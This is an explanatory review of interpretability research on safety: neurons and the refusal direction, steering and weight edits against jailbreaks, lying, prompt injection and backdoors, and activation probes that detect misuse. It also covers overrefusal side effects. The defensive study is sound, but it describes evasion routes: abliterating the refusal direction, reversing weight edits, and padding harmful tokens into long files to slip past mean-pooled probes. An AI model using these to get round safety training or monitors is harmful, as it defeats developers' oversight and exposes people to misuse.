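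In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), Anthropic Fellows reached a view similar to Goodfire's by looking at what neurons add to the residual stream. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by the inputs that activate it, but its output is the same in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons mostly stood for related concepts.

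Shone and Dunlap chose neurons in open-weight models by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained ones. Neurons are therefore most useful when a developer has no labelled examples, for instance when a new kind of misuse has just appeared.

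Heimersheim, another interpretability researcher, accepts that many neurons have clearer meanings than people thought but still considers superposition more likely than not. Models seem to perform more separate computations, such as looking up facts, than they have neurons, and he sees no way for them to do so if every neuron has one meaning. He also objects to some of Cammarata's experiments, which shrank a layer to as few as ten neurons and found no superposition. He would not have expected any in such a small layer, because nearly perpendicular directions are plentiful only in spaces with many dimensions. And he worries that the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly give a plausible but incomplete picture of what it does. Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence comes from its strongest activations, which partly addresses this last concern.

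These results don't settle whether neurons remain readable in the cases that matter most for safety. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether Goodfire's results hold for jailbreaks, gibberish and other unusual text. An attacker can choose inputs where weak activations or a neuron's rarer functions change the outcome, and an average over ordinary text is poor evidence about such inputs.

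### How many neurons carry safety?

Chen and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B before and after safety training, then copied more and more of the highest-scoring neurons from the safety-trained version of each model into the earlier one. With about 20,000 neurons copied, or 2.9 to 5.7 per cent of the total, the earlier version reached over 90 per cent of the safety-trained version's score. This recovered all of the improvement from safety training for Llama, 97 per cent of it for Mistral and 81 per cent for Gemma. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that they had not used to find the neurons, it recovered 71 to 82 per cent. The neurons therefore carry much of what safety training changed, including its effect on new requests.

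Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, found that the neurons consistently crucial for handling harmful requests make up a much smaller share, less than 1 per cent of the parameters. Most of these neurons are in the attention layers and in the first several layers, and different languages have different ones. Fine-tuning only these neurons cut Llama-3-8B's harmfulness score from 65.5 to 2.0.

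The two results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies use different units. Each neuron in Llama-2-7B has three sets of 4,096 weights, so 20,000 neurons (5.7 per cent of the model's neurons) contain about 246 million weights, or 3.6 per cent of its parameters.

The training method also limited where Chen and colleagues could find neurons. They used a form of fine-tuning that only rescales the activations in feed-forward layers, so the difference between their two models had to originate there. Zhao and colleagues counted neurons in the attention layers too. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) notes this disagreement about location and describes Zhao and colleagues' method as scoring neurons by ablation. Ablation identifies neurons that are necessary, while copying activations tests whether a group is sufficient. A group that can reproduce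 the whole effect of safety training probably has to be larger than a group of necessary neurons.

Finally, the researchers choose a cutoff. Chen and colleagues settled on 20,000 neurons because the curve had passed 90 per cent, and a 70 per cent target would have given fewer. *SafeNexus* (2026), a study of models that handle text, images and audio, sets its cutoff at the top 3 per cent of neurons in each layer. A claim that "safety takes up 5 per cent of the neurons" therefore means little unless it states the test and cutoff used.

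Few of these neurons seem to serve safety alone. Chen and colleagues found that the neurons for safety and helpfulness overlapped heavily, but that the two behaviours needed different activations. Setting the shared neurons to their values from helpfulness training made the models less safe, and using the values from safety training made them less helpful. Switching such neurons off would therefore affect helpfulness as well as refusals.

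### One direction for refusal

The best-known result on directions is *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). The researchers hypothesised that many kinds of harmful request produce the same intermediate signal in the residual stream, which then leads the model to refuse. They found a direction by applying the averaging method to harmful and harmless prompts. In 13 open chat models, removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. By the tests above, the direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

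Later studies have asked which parts of the model produce this signal. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) scores each neuron by how much it adds along the refusal direction r:

contribution = activation × (output vector · r)

With r = (1, 0), a neuron with activation 2 and output vector (1, 1) contributes 2. Neurons with a large positive score count as safety neurons. The paper applies the same measure to attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer. It argues that the heads have to find the harmful part of a prompt, because a neuron works on one token at a time and can't compare tokens, and that the neurons transform and stabilize the resulting signal. This division may be too strict, because a neuron can still respond to a harmful word at that word's own position. But a developer doesn't have to choose between neurons and directions, and can use the direction to find which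 neurons to examine.

Models can also refuse without the refusal direction. When Glass and colleagues fine-tuned models that had lost it, refusals came back by a different mechanism. The 2024 experiments found the mechanism that those models used at the time.

If all of safety were located in one part of the model, developers could protect that part during fine-tuning. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. They subtracted the weights before alignment training from the weights after it and extracted the directions of largest change. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either maths problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions. This made both kinds of training more effective than keeping the part along random directions did, which suggests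 that the directions weren't specific to safety. If they had been, they should have mattered more for the harmful training.

In another experiment, the researchers mixed harmful examples into the maths data and removed the part of the update along the alignment directions. This reduced harmfulness but also lowered maths accuracy. In the aligned models, the main directions of the maths update overlapped more with those of the harmful update than either did with those of the reversed alignment update, although reversing alignment also makes a model less safe.

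Ponkshe and colleagues found no separate region in the activations either. The activations from two sets of harmful prompts sometimes overlapped less with each other than with those from maths prompts. They conclude from this that safe and harmful behaviour can't be separated linearly, which seems to contradict the evidence for a refusal direction.

The two findings are compatible because the measure of overlap compares the directions along which activations are largest. Suppose two harmful prompts produce the activations (9, 2) and (−8, 2), and two harmless ones produce (8, 1) and (−9, 1). Both sets lie mostly along the first coordinate, so their main directions are nearly the same, but the second coordinate separates them perfectly. Similarly, a model can have a small, specific signal for refusal even if safe and harmful answers draw on the same knowledge and skills. The evidence against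 safety subspaces therefore counts most against defences that block whole regions of the weights during fine-tuning, and less against reading or changing a single direction.

### What is easy to find is easy to remove

A behaviour concentrated in a few neurons or one direction is easier for a developer to measure, strengthen and check after each update, but the concentration helps an attacker who has the weights just as much. They can find the refusal direction with two sets of prompts and no training, and removing it stops most refusals. Safety neurons carry a similar risk because an attacker who finds the few per cent of neurons that changed in safety training can try to change them back.

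Spreading the behaviour across several directions would make such an attack harder. Suppose a model refuses when the refusal signal is at least 5. If one direction supplies a signal of 10, removing it leaves no signal and the model stops refusing. If five perpendicular directions supply 2 each, removing one leaves 8 and the model still refuses. The attacker would have to find and remove at least three, and each removal might damage other abilities. But the behaviour would also be harder for the developer to inspect, and a check of only one direction would miss most of it.

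Training seems to affect how concentrated refusal is. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) links concentration to the training method, and a study of checkpoints from Safety Pretraining, a project that builds safety into the pretraining data, found that the choice of data affects how well refusals survive the removal of the refusal direction. A developer planning an open-weight release could therefore compare training recipes by repeatedly finding and removing the strongest refusal direction in each resulting model, and counting how many removals it takes before the model stops refusing.

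Even when developers have accurately located a behaviour, they cannot infer from its location where to intervene. Hase, Bansal and colleagues showed this for facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). At the time, researchers located a fact by scrambling the part of a prompt that named its subject, then restoring the activations one layer at a time to see which layer brought back the right answer. How strongly a layer restored the answer barely predicted how well an edit there would work, and edits in other layers often worked better than edits in the layer this method picked out.

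The structure of the residual stream helps explain this. If layer 6 adds a fact to the stream, an edit in layer 12 can add something that outweighs it. The fact remains in the weights of layer 6, which may be acceptable when updating a country's capital but not when removing dangerous knowledge. A developer can therefore change what a model does by editing whichever layer gives the best results in tests, but has to find every place that stores the knowledge to erase it.

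## Changing the behaviour of a finished model

A developer may want to change a finished model's behaviour without training it again. For example, the model may lie when a system prompt tells it to, or refuse a harmful request but answer it once a user adds a jailbreak. The developer can steer the model by changing its activations each time it runs, or make a small permanent edit to its weights. Editing gave better results than steering in two 2026 comparisons, but neither shows that the advantage came from changing weights rather than activations.

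### Steering at run time

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) divides steering into three stages: generating candidate directions, selecting one, and applying it. The candidates usually come from applying the averaging method once at each layer.

To select a direction, the developer tries different layers and strengths on validation data. Siu and colleagues searched every second layer from about a quarter to four fifths of the way through the model, because earlier work had found that steering works best in the middle layers. They also checked each setting on ordinary instructions and discarded any setting that changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of more than 0.1.

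The developer then has to decide where to apply the direction. One of the five methods in *SteeringSafety* removes it from every token in every layer. Another adds it in a single layer, only to the tokens after the instruction. Two teams that start with the same direction can therefore get different results.

Strength matters just as much. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, steered Llama-2-70B towards refusing harmful requests that came with a jailbreak:

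| Steering strength | Harmful requests refused | Accuracy on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.6 per cent | 51.8 per cent |
| 0.5 | 74.3 per cent | 50.4 per cent |
| 1.0 | 78.9 per cent | 48.1 per cent |
| 1.5 | 79.4 per cent | 37.9 per cent |
| 2.0 | 57.7 per cent | 23.0 per cent |

Raising the steering strength from 1.0 to 1.5 increased refusals by half a percentage point and reduced accuracy by ten points, so most developers would stop at 1.0. At 2.0, the model refused less often than it did without steering, probably because its answers had stopped making sense.

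Steering can work well as a defence when the developer tests the direction carefully. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) used it against indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent reads. The direction came from pairs of episodes that differed only in whether the model obeyed the hidden instruction. Russinovich set the tests in advance and kept the direction only if it controlled the behaviour and preserved the model's abilities. The defence subtracts the direction at every token that a tool returns, but not at tokens the user wrote.

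On five open models with 8 to 106 billion parameters, the success rate of new attacks fell from 21–100 per cent to 0–17 per cent. The models kept 93 to 100 per cent of their performance on harmless tasks, but lost more when they had to reason about the steered text. Attacks that used the model's gradients with the defence in place succeeded in at most 2 of 52 episodes.

Other behaviours are harder to steer. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Tan and others in which many behaviours did not respond at any layer or strength, and some vectors had the opposite of the intended effect. A good average can hide such failures. If a vector raises a model's honesty score by 4 points on half of the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half, the average still rises by 1. Developers should therefore also check the results for individual prompts.

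Steering a model more strongly doesn't always produce more of the same behaviour. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each work for one task but, when added together, steer the model towards an unrelated one. Vectors made by averaging may be more predictable, since Hewitt set out to find these counterexamples. But the counterexamples still show that a developer who changes the strength or combines two vectors has to test the model again.

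Combining behaviours seems to be easier with weights. According to *First-Order Steering* (2026), weight changes from separate fine-tuning runs can often be merged accurately, while steering vectors remain difficult to combine. The paper's method converts weight changes into steering vectors that combine better than ordinary ones.

### Three ways to edit the weights

Weight arithmetic starts with two short fine-tuning runs. The developer trains one copy of the model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, then adds a multiple of the difference to the original weights:

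θ′ = θ + β(θ₊ − θ₋)

Here θ₊ and θ₋ are the weights of the two copies, and β sets the strength of the change. Suppose a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.53 in a copy trained on honest answers and 0.51 in a copy trained on lies. Both copies learned the format of the training answers, which raised the weight by 0.02. Learning honesty raised it by another 0.01 in the first copy, and learning to lie lowered it by 0.01 in the second. Subtracting the second copy's weight from the first cancels the effect of the format and leaves 0.02. With β = 0.5, half of that is added to the original weight, which becomes 0.51.

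*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that Ilharco and others added and removed behaviours in weight space in 2023. In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025), Fierro and Roger applied a contrastive version of this method to flattery and other behaviours. They found that it often generalized further than activation steering before the model's general abilities declined.

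Other edits need no training at all. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, wanted models to stop lying on command. They gave each model a small set of general-knowledge questions or statements, once with an instruction to answer falsely and once with an instruction to answer truthfully. They recorded how active each input to each weight matrix was in the two cases, and ranked every weight w by:

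score = |w| × (activity when told to lie − 2.7 × activity when told to be truthful)

The factor of 2.7 means that a weight scores above zero only if its input is much more active when the model is told to lie. The method then selects the top 4 per cent of weights in each matrix and multiplies them by the same number. The researchers used validation data to choose this number from a range of 0.75 (which weakens the weights slightly) to −0.25 (which reverses their sign).

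For example, if a weight of −0.2 has an input whose activity is 10 when the model is ordered to lie and 2 otherwise, its score is 0.2 × (10 − 5.4) = 0.92. A weight of 0.5 with activities of 10 and 4 scores 0.5 × (10 − 10.8) = −0.4, so the method ranks the smaller weight higher. Multiplying the smaller weight by −0.25 changes it from −0.2 to 0.05.

Steer2Edit, the method that Sun and colleagues developed, begins with an ordinary steering direction but uses it to decide which attention heads and neurons to edit. For each one, it computes the cosine similarity between the direction and the component's average output. Components with a similarity near zero stay as they are. The others receive the edit:

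ΔW = λ v̂ k̂ᵀ

Here v̂ is the unit vector along the direction, so the edit changes the output only along that direction. The vector k̂ makes the edit strongest on inputs where the component already writes along the direction. Once the similarity passes a threshold, λ grows with it.

If the direction is (1, 0) and an active neuron has the output vector (0.6, 0.8), their similarity is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5 and λ set to twice the excess, λ is 0.2 and the output vector becomes (0.8, 0.8). A neuron with the output vector (0.3, 0.95) has a similarity of about 0.3, so it doesn't change. Unlike plain steering, the edit takes effect only when the neuron fires.

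### Do edits work better than steering?

Sun and colleagues compared Steer2Edit with several steering methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Two of these methods also act on selected parts of the model, ITI on attention heads and AUSteer on individual units. In the table, safety is the share of harmful jailbreak requests that the model refused, and accuracy is the average over mathematics, programming and common-sense questions.

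| Method | Safety | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 49.9 per cent | 35.5 per cent |
| ITI, balanced setting | 70.5 per cent | 27.2 per cent |
| ITI, safest setting | 81.8 per cent | 9.0 per cent |
| AUSteer, balanced setting | 77.2 per cent | 30.2 per cent |
| AUSteer, safest setting | 87.5 per cent | 16.0 per cent |
| Steer2Edit | 88.2 per cent | 28.0 per cent |

Steer2Edit was the safest of the methods with similar accuracy, but that accuracy was well below the original model's. The loss of accuracy depends on the model. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also takes images, Steer2Edit raised safety from 73.9 to 98.2 per cent and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

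Steer2Edit also raised the share of harmless but risky-sounding requests that the Llama model refused, from 60.1 per cent to 66.4 per cent. Ordinary steering that caused about as many mistaken refusals reached a safety score of only 60.5 per cent.

Sun and colleagues point out that each method in the comparison chose its own components. Steer2Edit may therefore have performed best because it chose better heads and neurons, rather than because it changed weights. A fairer test would steer and edit the same components.

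Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues compared their edit with steering and with a system prompt that asks for honest or fair answers. To test honesty, they used two sets of questions in which the model is told to lie, LIARS' BENCH and AI Liar, and counted how often it still gave the answer it gives when asked plainly. They also built a separate edit to counter orders to write sexist answers. The figures are averages over five small models for each behaviour.

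| Method | Honest, LIARS' BENCH | Honest, AI Liar | Sexist answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 63.0 per cent | 54.5 per cent | 57.9 per cent |
| System prompt | 77.4 per cent | 53.8 per cent | 30.2 per cent |
| Steering | 78.7 per cent | 74.8 per cent | 50.9 per cent |
| Weight edit | 84.9 per cent | 79.4 per cent | 24.3 per cent |

The edit had the best average in all three tests. For honesty, its lead over the strongest alternative was statistically clear on three of the five models.

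The difference was larger when the order to lie came in a new form. In an experiment on four models, the researchers built each intervention from one of seven prompt formats and tested it on the others. In new formats with a single exchange, the edited models answered honestly 95.8 per cent of the time, compared with 83.4 per cent for the steered models and 65.3 per cent for the unchanged ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average result for steering varied by up to 29.5 points depending on the format it was built from, while the result for the edit varied by only 2.6 points.

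Longer conversations were a problem for both methods. The edit still helped on Llama and Qwen, but the edited Phi and Falcon models were less honest than the originals.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of editing weights either, because the steering acted on one layer and the edit on all of them. In the first two honesty tests, steering several layers at once still scored 4.2 and 5.3 points below the edit, so the number of layers is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

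### Would a prompt or fine-tuning do as well?

*AxBench* (2025) compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning on a simpler task, in which Gemma 2 models have to work a given concept into their answers. A judge scores each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

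The overall score is zero if any of the three scores is zero. A fluent answer that is full of the concept but ignores the question therefore scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1.3. Prompting scored highest, followed by fine-tuning, and directions from sparse autoencoders scored poorly.

The last result may be due more to how researchers chose the directions than to the directions themselves. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled directions with a supervised method and came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA.

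Prompting is easy in *AxBench* because nothing else in the conversation contradicts the request. When the system prompt ordered the models to lie, a request for honesty raised the share of honest answers by 14 points on LIARS' BENCH and had no effect on AI Liar, as the table above shows. Whoever controls the system prompt can also delete the request, but can't remove an edit that way. A developer who controls the prompt can use both. Together, the edit and the request for fairness cut sexist answers to 11.9 per cent, half the rate with the edit alone.

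Fine-tuning did worse than Steer2Edit when both had only a small set of examples. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same refusals they had used to find the direction. Changing all the weights made the models refuse more jailbreaks, but it often made them refuse harmless questions too. A minimal LoRA adapter had almost no effect. Fine-tuning might do better with more data, including examples of when to help.

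*A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, April 2026) made a broader comparison, testing eight methods on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Prompting reduced unsafe answers but tended to make the models less truthful, more biased and more likely to refuse harmless requests. Changing activations or weights worked better for truthfulness and bias but often made the models less useful in general. Methods that adjust the probabilities of tokens as the model writes them brought small gains with only minor drawbacks.

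Si and colleagues put steering and weight editing in the same category, so a developer can't use their results to choose between the two. They also reviewed 27 papers on training-free methods and found that 22 were about unsafe answers or jailbreaks, with little attention to what else the methods change.

### Side effects on other behaviours

*SteeringSafety* was designed to measure those other changes. Siu and colleagues steered three models towards answering harmful requests, hallucinating less or showing less bias, and tested each on 17 datasets. They call the unintended change entanglement and compute it over all the datasets outside the target:

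entanglement = √(mean of (score after − score before)²)

Squaring keeps gains and losses from cancelling out. If steering raises one score by 6 points and lowers another by 6, the average change is zero but the entanglement is 6.

Reasoning hardly changed, with an average entanglement below 2 per cent. Social behaviour changed the most, with scores falling by as much as 76 per cent. Models steered to answer harmful requests also became more flattering and did more to prolong conversations. Someone who tested the steered models only on reasoning questions would have missed these changes.

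The same intervention could also have different side effects on different models. Steering against hallucinations that contradict the material in the prompt moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Siu and colleagues also tried conditional steering, which acts only on some inputs and should therefore affect the model's other behaviour less. It still left Llama partly jailbroken and much more biased. A developer can't rely on side-effect tests from another model, even one of similar size.

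Weight edits have side effects too. The edits against sexist answers lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.5 to 5.4 percentage points. The edit against lying made four models 8 to 29 points less likely to comply with legitimate requests for false statements, usually because they corrected the facts instead. It had no effect on lies that a model had an incentive to tell. The edit seems to have made the models less likely to follow instructions to say something false, rather than more honest in general.

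*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026), an attempt to disable backdoors by steering, warns that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers. A steered model may still pick the right letter when it can no longer write a coherent paragraph.

### Models that correct themselves while steered

A large model that is being steered may partly recover in the middle of an answer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards unrelated concepts. In one case, they steered Llama-3.3-70B towards body positions while it explained how to calculate a probability. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly sensible explanation, although the steering was still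 on.

The model restarted and improved its answer in 3.8 per cent of responses, compared with under 1 per cent for the four smaller models. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 responses. McKenzie and colleagues counted only recoveries stated explicitly in the response, so the true rate may be higher.

They tested whether the model was simply reacting to its own off-topic text by giving an unsteered copy the beginning of an off-topic answer. The copy restarted 7 to 13.5 per cent of the time and succeeded in about 95 per cent of those cases, so a special ability to sense steering isn't needed to explain the restarts. It is harder to explain why the text after a restart stayed on topic better than the steered model's continuations of an equally long on-topic passage.

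The researchers also identified 26 sparse autoencoder directions associated with self-correction. Switching them off lowered the rate of successful recovery from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent, so these directions contribute to the behaviour but don't account for most of it.

This resistance could protect a model against someone who steers it for harmful purposes, but it could also weaken a developer's safety steering. At 3.8 per cent, the effect is too small to matter much in most uses, but adding an instruction to stop and get back on track raised it to 14.8 per cent. A user might be able to weaken safety steering with a similar instruction, although these experiments used irrelevant concepts, not safety behaviours such as refusal.

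### Why predicting a behaviour is not controlling it

A direction can predict a behaviour well without influencing it. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 3 when a model is uncertain about a fact and 0 when it is certain, while the second coordinate determines which answer it gives. A probe on the first coordinate will predict errors, because models are often wrong when they are uncertain. Subtracting 3 from that coordinate makes the probe predict a correct answer, but the model still gives the wrong one because the second coordinate is unchanged.

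Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, looked for a gap between detecting errors and correcting them in seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They asked each model 500 trivia questions and trained probes to predict from its activations whether its answer would be wrong. In the larger models, the probes did better than chance. The researchers then steered the models' activations along the direction that separated right answers from wrong ones, at six strengths and with both signs. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected any wrong answers.

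Roy and colleagues suggest that the direction may accompany hallucination without causing it, or that the steering may have been too crude, since it acted on one layer and only at the position just before the answer. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The second deserves some weight because even a random disturbance usually corrects a few wrong answers, so correcting none may mean that the steering barely affected the models.

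The test was also demanding. An answer counted as corrected only if the steered model gave the right person or place, so "I don't know" would have counted as a failure. A single vector can't contain the answers to 500 different questions. At best, it could bring out facts that the model had already learned but failed to give.

Siu and colleagues had more success with Llama-3.1-8B. Two of their methods raised its accuracy on factual questions by 50 per cent over its starting level, but the same kind of steering did very little for Gemma and Qwen. So steering can sometimes reduce hallucination, but we can't tell when it will from a probe's accuracy.

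*CounterSteer* describes a similar case, in which attacks change only a detail of the agent's action, such as the recipient of an email that the user did ask for. The defence stopped only 13 of 18 such attacks. Russinovich could read the model's decision from its activations while the model was writing the detail, but none of the steering he tested removed that decision.

Harabor and colleagues found the same problem with backdoors. A backdoored model behaves normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. Anthropic had shown earlier that simple probes can detect when such a model is about to misbehave. Harabor and colleagues built a direction from the six questions in Anthropic's work and used it to steer 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters, but it worked no better than random directions. No single setting switched off the backdoor across a family of models without breaking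 the models.

A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor normally doesn't know the trigger.

### What remains once the weights are released

Steering normally doesn't change the model's weights, so anyone who downloads them gets the unsteered version. The developer of a closed model can apply a steering vector to only the tokens that need it, as *CounterSteer* does with text from tools. A permanent edit to the weights can't be limited to certain tokens. But as Sun and colleagues note, steering complicates the optimized software that companies use to serve models, while an edited model runs on that software exactly as the original does.

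An edit to the weights is saved in the model file, so changing the prompt doesn't remove it. It doesn't stop someone from changing the weights again, and Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues state that they assume nobody will. Their experiments show that an attacker would need to do little, since scaling the selected weights up instead of down made Llama-3.1-8B lie about 12 percentage points more often, though asking the model to lie had a larger effect.

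People already edit many released models. Over 9,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the direction for refusal. Some have been downloaded millions of times, according to Harabor and colleagues.

If the developer has already released the original model, an attacker can download it instead of reversing the edit. The attacker can also compare the two versions to see exactly which weights changed. If the edit was made with weight arithmetic, adding the same difference with the opposite sign restores the original. A developer who plans to rely on an edit in an open release should therefore keep the unedited weights private and measure how much fine-tuning it takes to bring the old behaviour back.

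## Detecting misuse from a model's activations

A developer can also leave a dangerous ability in a model and try to catch the people who misuse it. A probe can help by computing a score from activations the model already produces, which is faster and cheaper than having a second language model read every conversation. The probe only needs a direction that predicts a behaviour, even if steering along that direction would not control it.

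Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

### Building a probe

The developer starts by labelling examples. To detect requests for help with cyberattacks, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used attacks, ordinary traffic and "hard negatives". Hard negatives are harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Without them, a probe might learn to flag anything about cybersecurity. A developer with no labelled examples can use individual neurons as detectors, though these are usually less accurate than probes.

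A label can apply to a whole conversation or to part of it. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at Reflection AI had a language model divide conversations into passages and label each one. If a user asks for malware and the model refuses, the request is labeled harmful but the refusal isn't. Probes trained on these labels were better at finding the harmful passages than probes trained on one label per conversation, which were slightly better at telling whether a conversation contained any harm.

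Next, the developer chooses which layers to read. Google DeepMind used a single layer near the middle of the model, and Reflection AI tried three and kept one. Anthropic joined the activations from all layers into one long vector. Its probe missed more attacks when it read fewer layers.

The probe then gives each token t a score, z_t = w·h_t + b, and the developer has to combine these scores into one verdict on the prompt. Suppose harmful tokens score 4, harmless ones score −2, and the probe flags a prompt whose combined score is above 0. If the developer takes the mean, a prompt with 20 harmful and 30 harmless tokens scores 0.4, so the probe flags it. If an attacker pastes the same 20 tokens into a harmless 10,000-token file, the mean falls to −1.99 and the probe misses the attack.

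Taking the highest token score instead would catch both prompts, but it makes false alarms more likely in long prompts. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of a stray high score, a harmless prompt of a million tokens would set off an alarm 63 per cent of the time. A compromise is to average the scores over short windows and take the highest average. In a window of ten tokens, one stray 4 among nine scores of −2 averages −1.4, which is too low for an alarm, while ten harmful tokens in a row still average 4.

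Kramár and colleagues found the same pattern with real prompts of up to about a million tokens, although they had trained these probes only on short ones:

| How the probe combines token scores | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| Average with learned weights | 87.9 per cent | 0.0 per cent |
| Highest scores | 0.4 per cent | 7.8 per cent |
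| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 3.0 per cent | 1.2 per cent |

Training on long prompts also solved most of the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

Anthropic's probe scores an answer while the model is still writing it, although each training label covers a whole exchange. An answer may begin harmlessly and become harmful later, and training should not teach the probe that the beginning was harmful too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's loss by its score, after averaging the scores over 16 tokens:

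weight of token t = exp(z_t) ÷ sum of exp(z) over all tokens

If one token scores −3 and another scores 2, the first gets 0.7 per cent of the weight and the second gets 99.3 per cent. The harmless beginning of a harmful answer therefore hardly affects training. In a harmless answer, most of the weight goes to the token closest to causing a false alarm.

Finally, the developer sets the threshold for an alarm. Kramár and colleagues calculate a weighted average of the error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. Suppose one threshold gives error rates of 0.5, 10 and 10 per cent, in that order. Its weighted error is (50 × 0.5 + 5 × 10 + 2 × 10) ÷ 57, or about 1.7 per cent. A lower threshold might give rates of 2, 4 and 20 per cent, and a weighted error of about 2.8 per cent. The developer would choose the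 first threshold, although it misses more than twice as many attacks.

### Why most alarms are false

The weight on ordinary traffic is so high because misuse is rare. Let p be the share of conversations that involve misuse, r the share of misuse that the probe catches, and f the share of harmless conversations that it flags. Then:

share of alarms that are real = pr ÷ (pr + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 100 out of a million conversations involve misuse, and the probe catches 90 per cent of them with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It raises 90 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Catching all 100 would barely change that proportion. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05 per cent would reduce the false alarms to about 500, and about 15 per cent of alarms would be real.

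A developer who blocked every flagged conversation would therefore mostly block innocent users. It would be better to use the probe to choose which conversations get a second check that takes more compute. Suppose a second classifier confirms 95 per cent of the real alarms and 1 per cent of the false ones. About 86 real and 100 false alarms remain, so nearly half are real. This works only if the probe and the classifier make different mistakes, because a classifier that flagged the same harmless conversations would remove few false alarms.

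### Probes that pass doubtful cases on

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ uses this two-stage design to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe scores every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, a text classifier based on the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system takes a weighted average of the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than the scores of two text classifiers did with each other, so the two stages probably make somewhat different mistakes.

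Anthropic ran the system on real traffic for a month from December 2025, in a trial that did not affect users' answers. The probe sent 5.5 per cent of exchanges to a second classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal.

Anthropic also paid people to find jailbreaks. An attack counted as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The table compares the system with three earlier ones that used only text classifiers:

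| System | Relative computation | Serious attacks per million attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073 per cent |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038 per cent |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036 per cent |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050 per cent |

The new system clearly saves computation, but the improvement in security is much less certain because the last figure comes from a single serious attack in about 198,000 attempts. The system in the third row would have had one or two serious attacks in the same number of attempts, given its rate. Nobody found an attack on the new system that answered all eight questions in that much detail.

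Google DeepMind's two-stage version uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and sends the cases in between to a language model. Sending about 8 per cent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. The company now uses probes against cyber misuse in Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues report that their results informed the design.

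### Finding harm inside a long session

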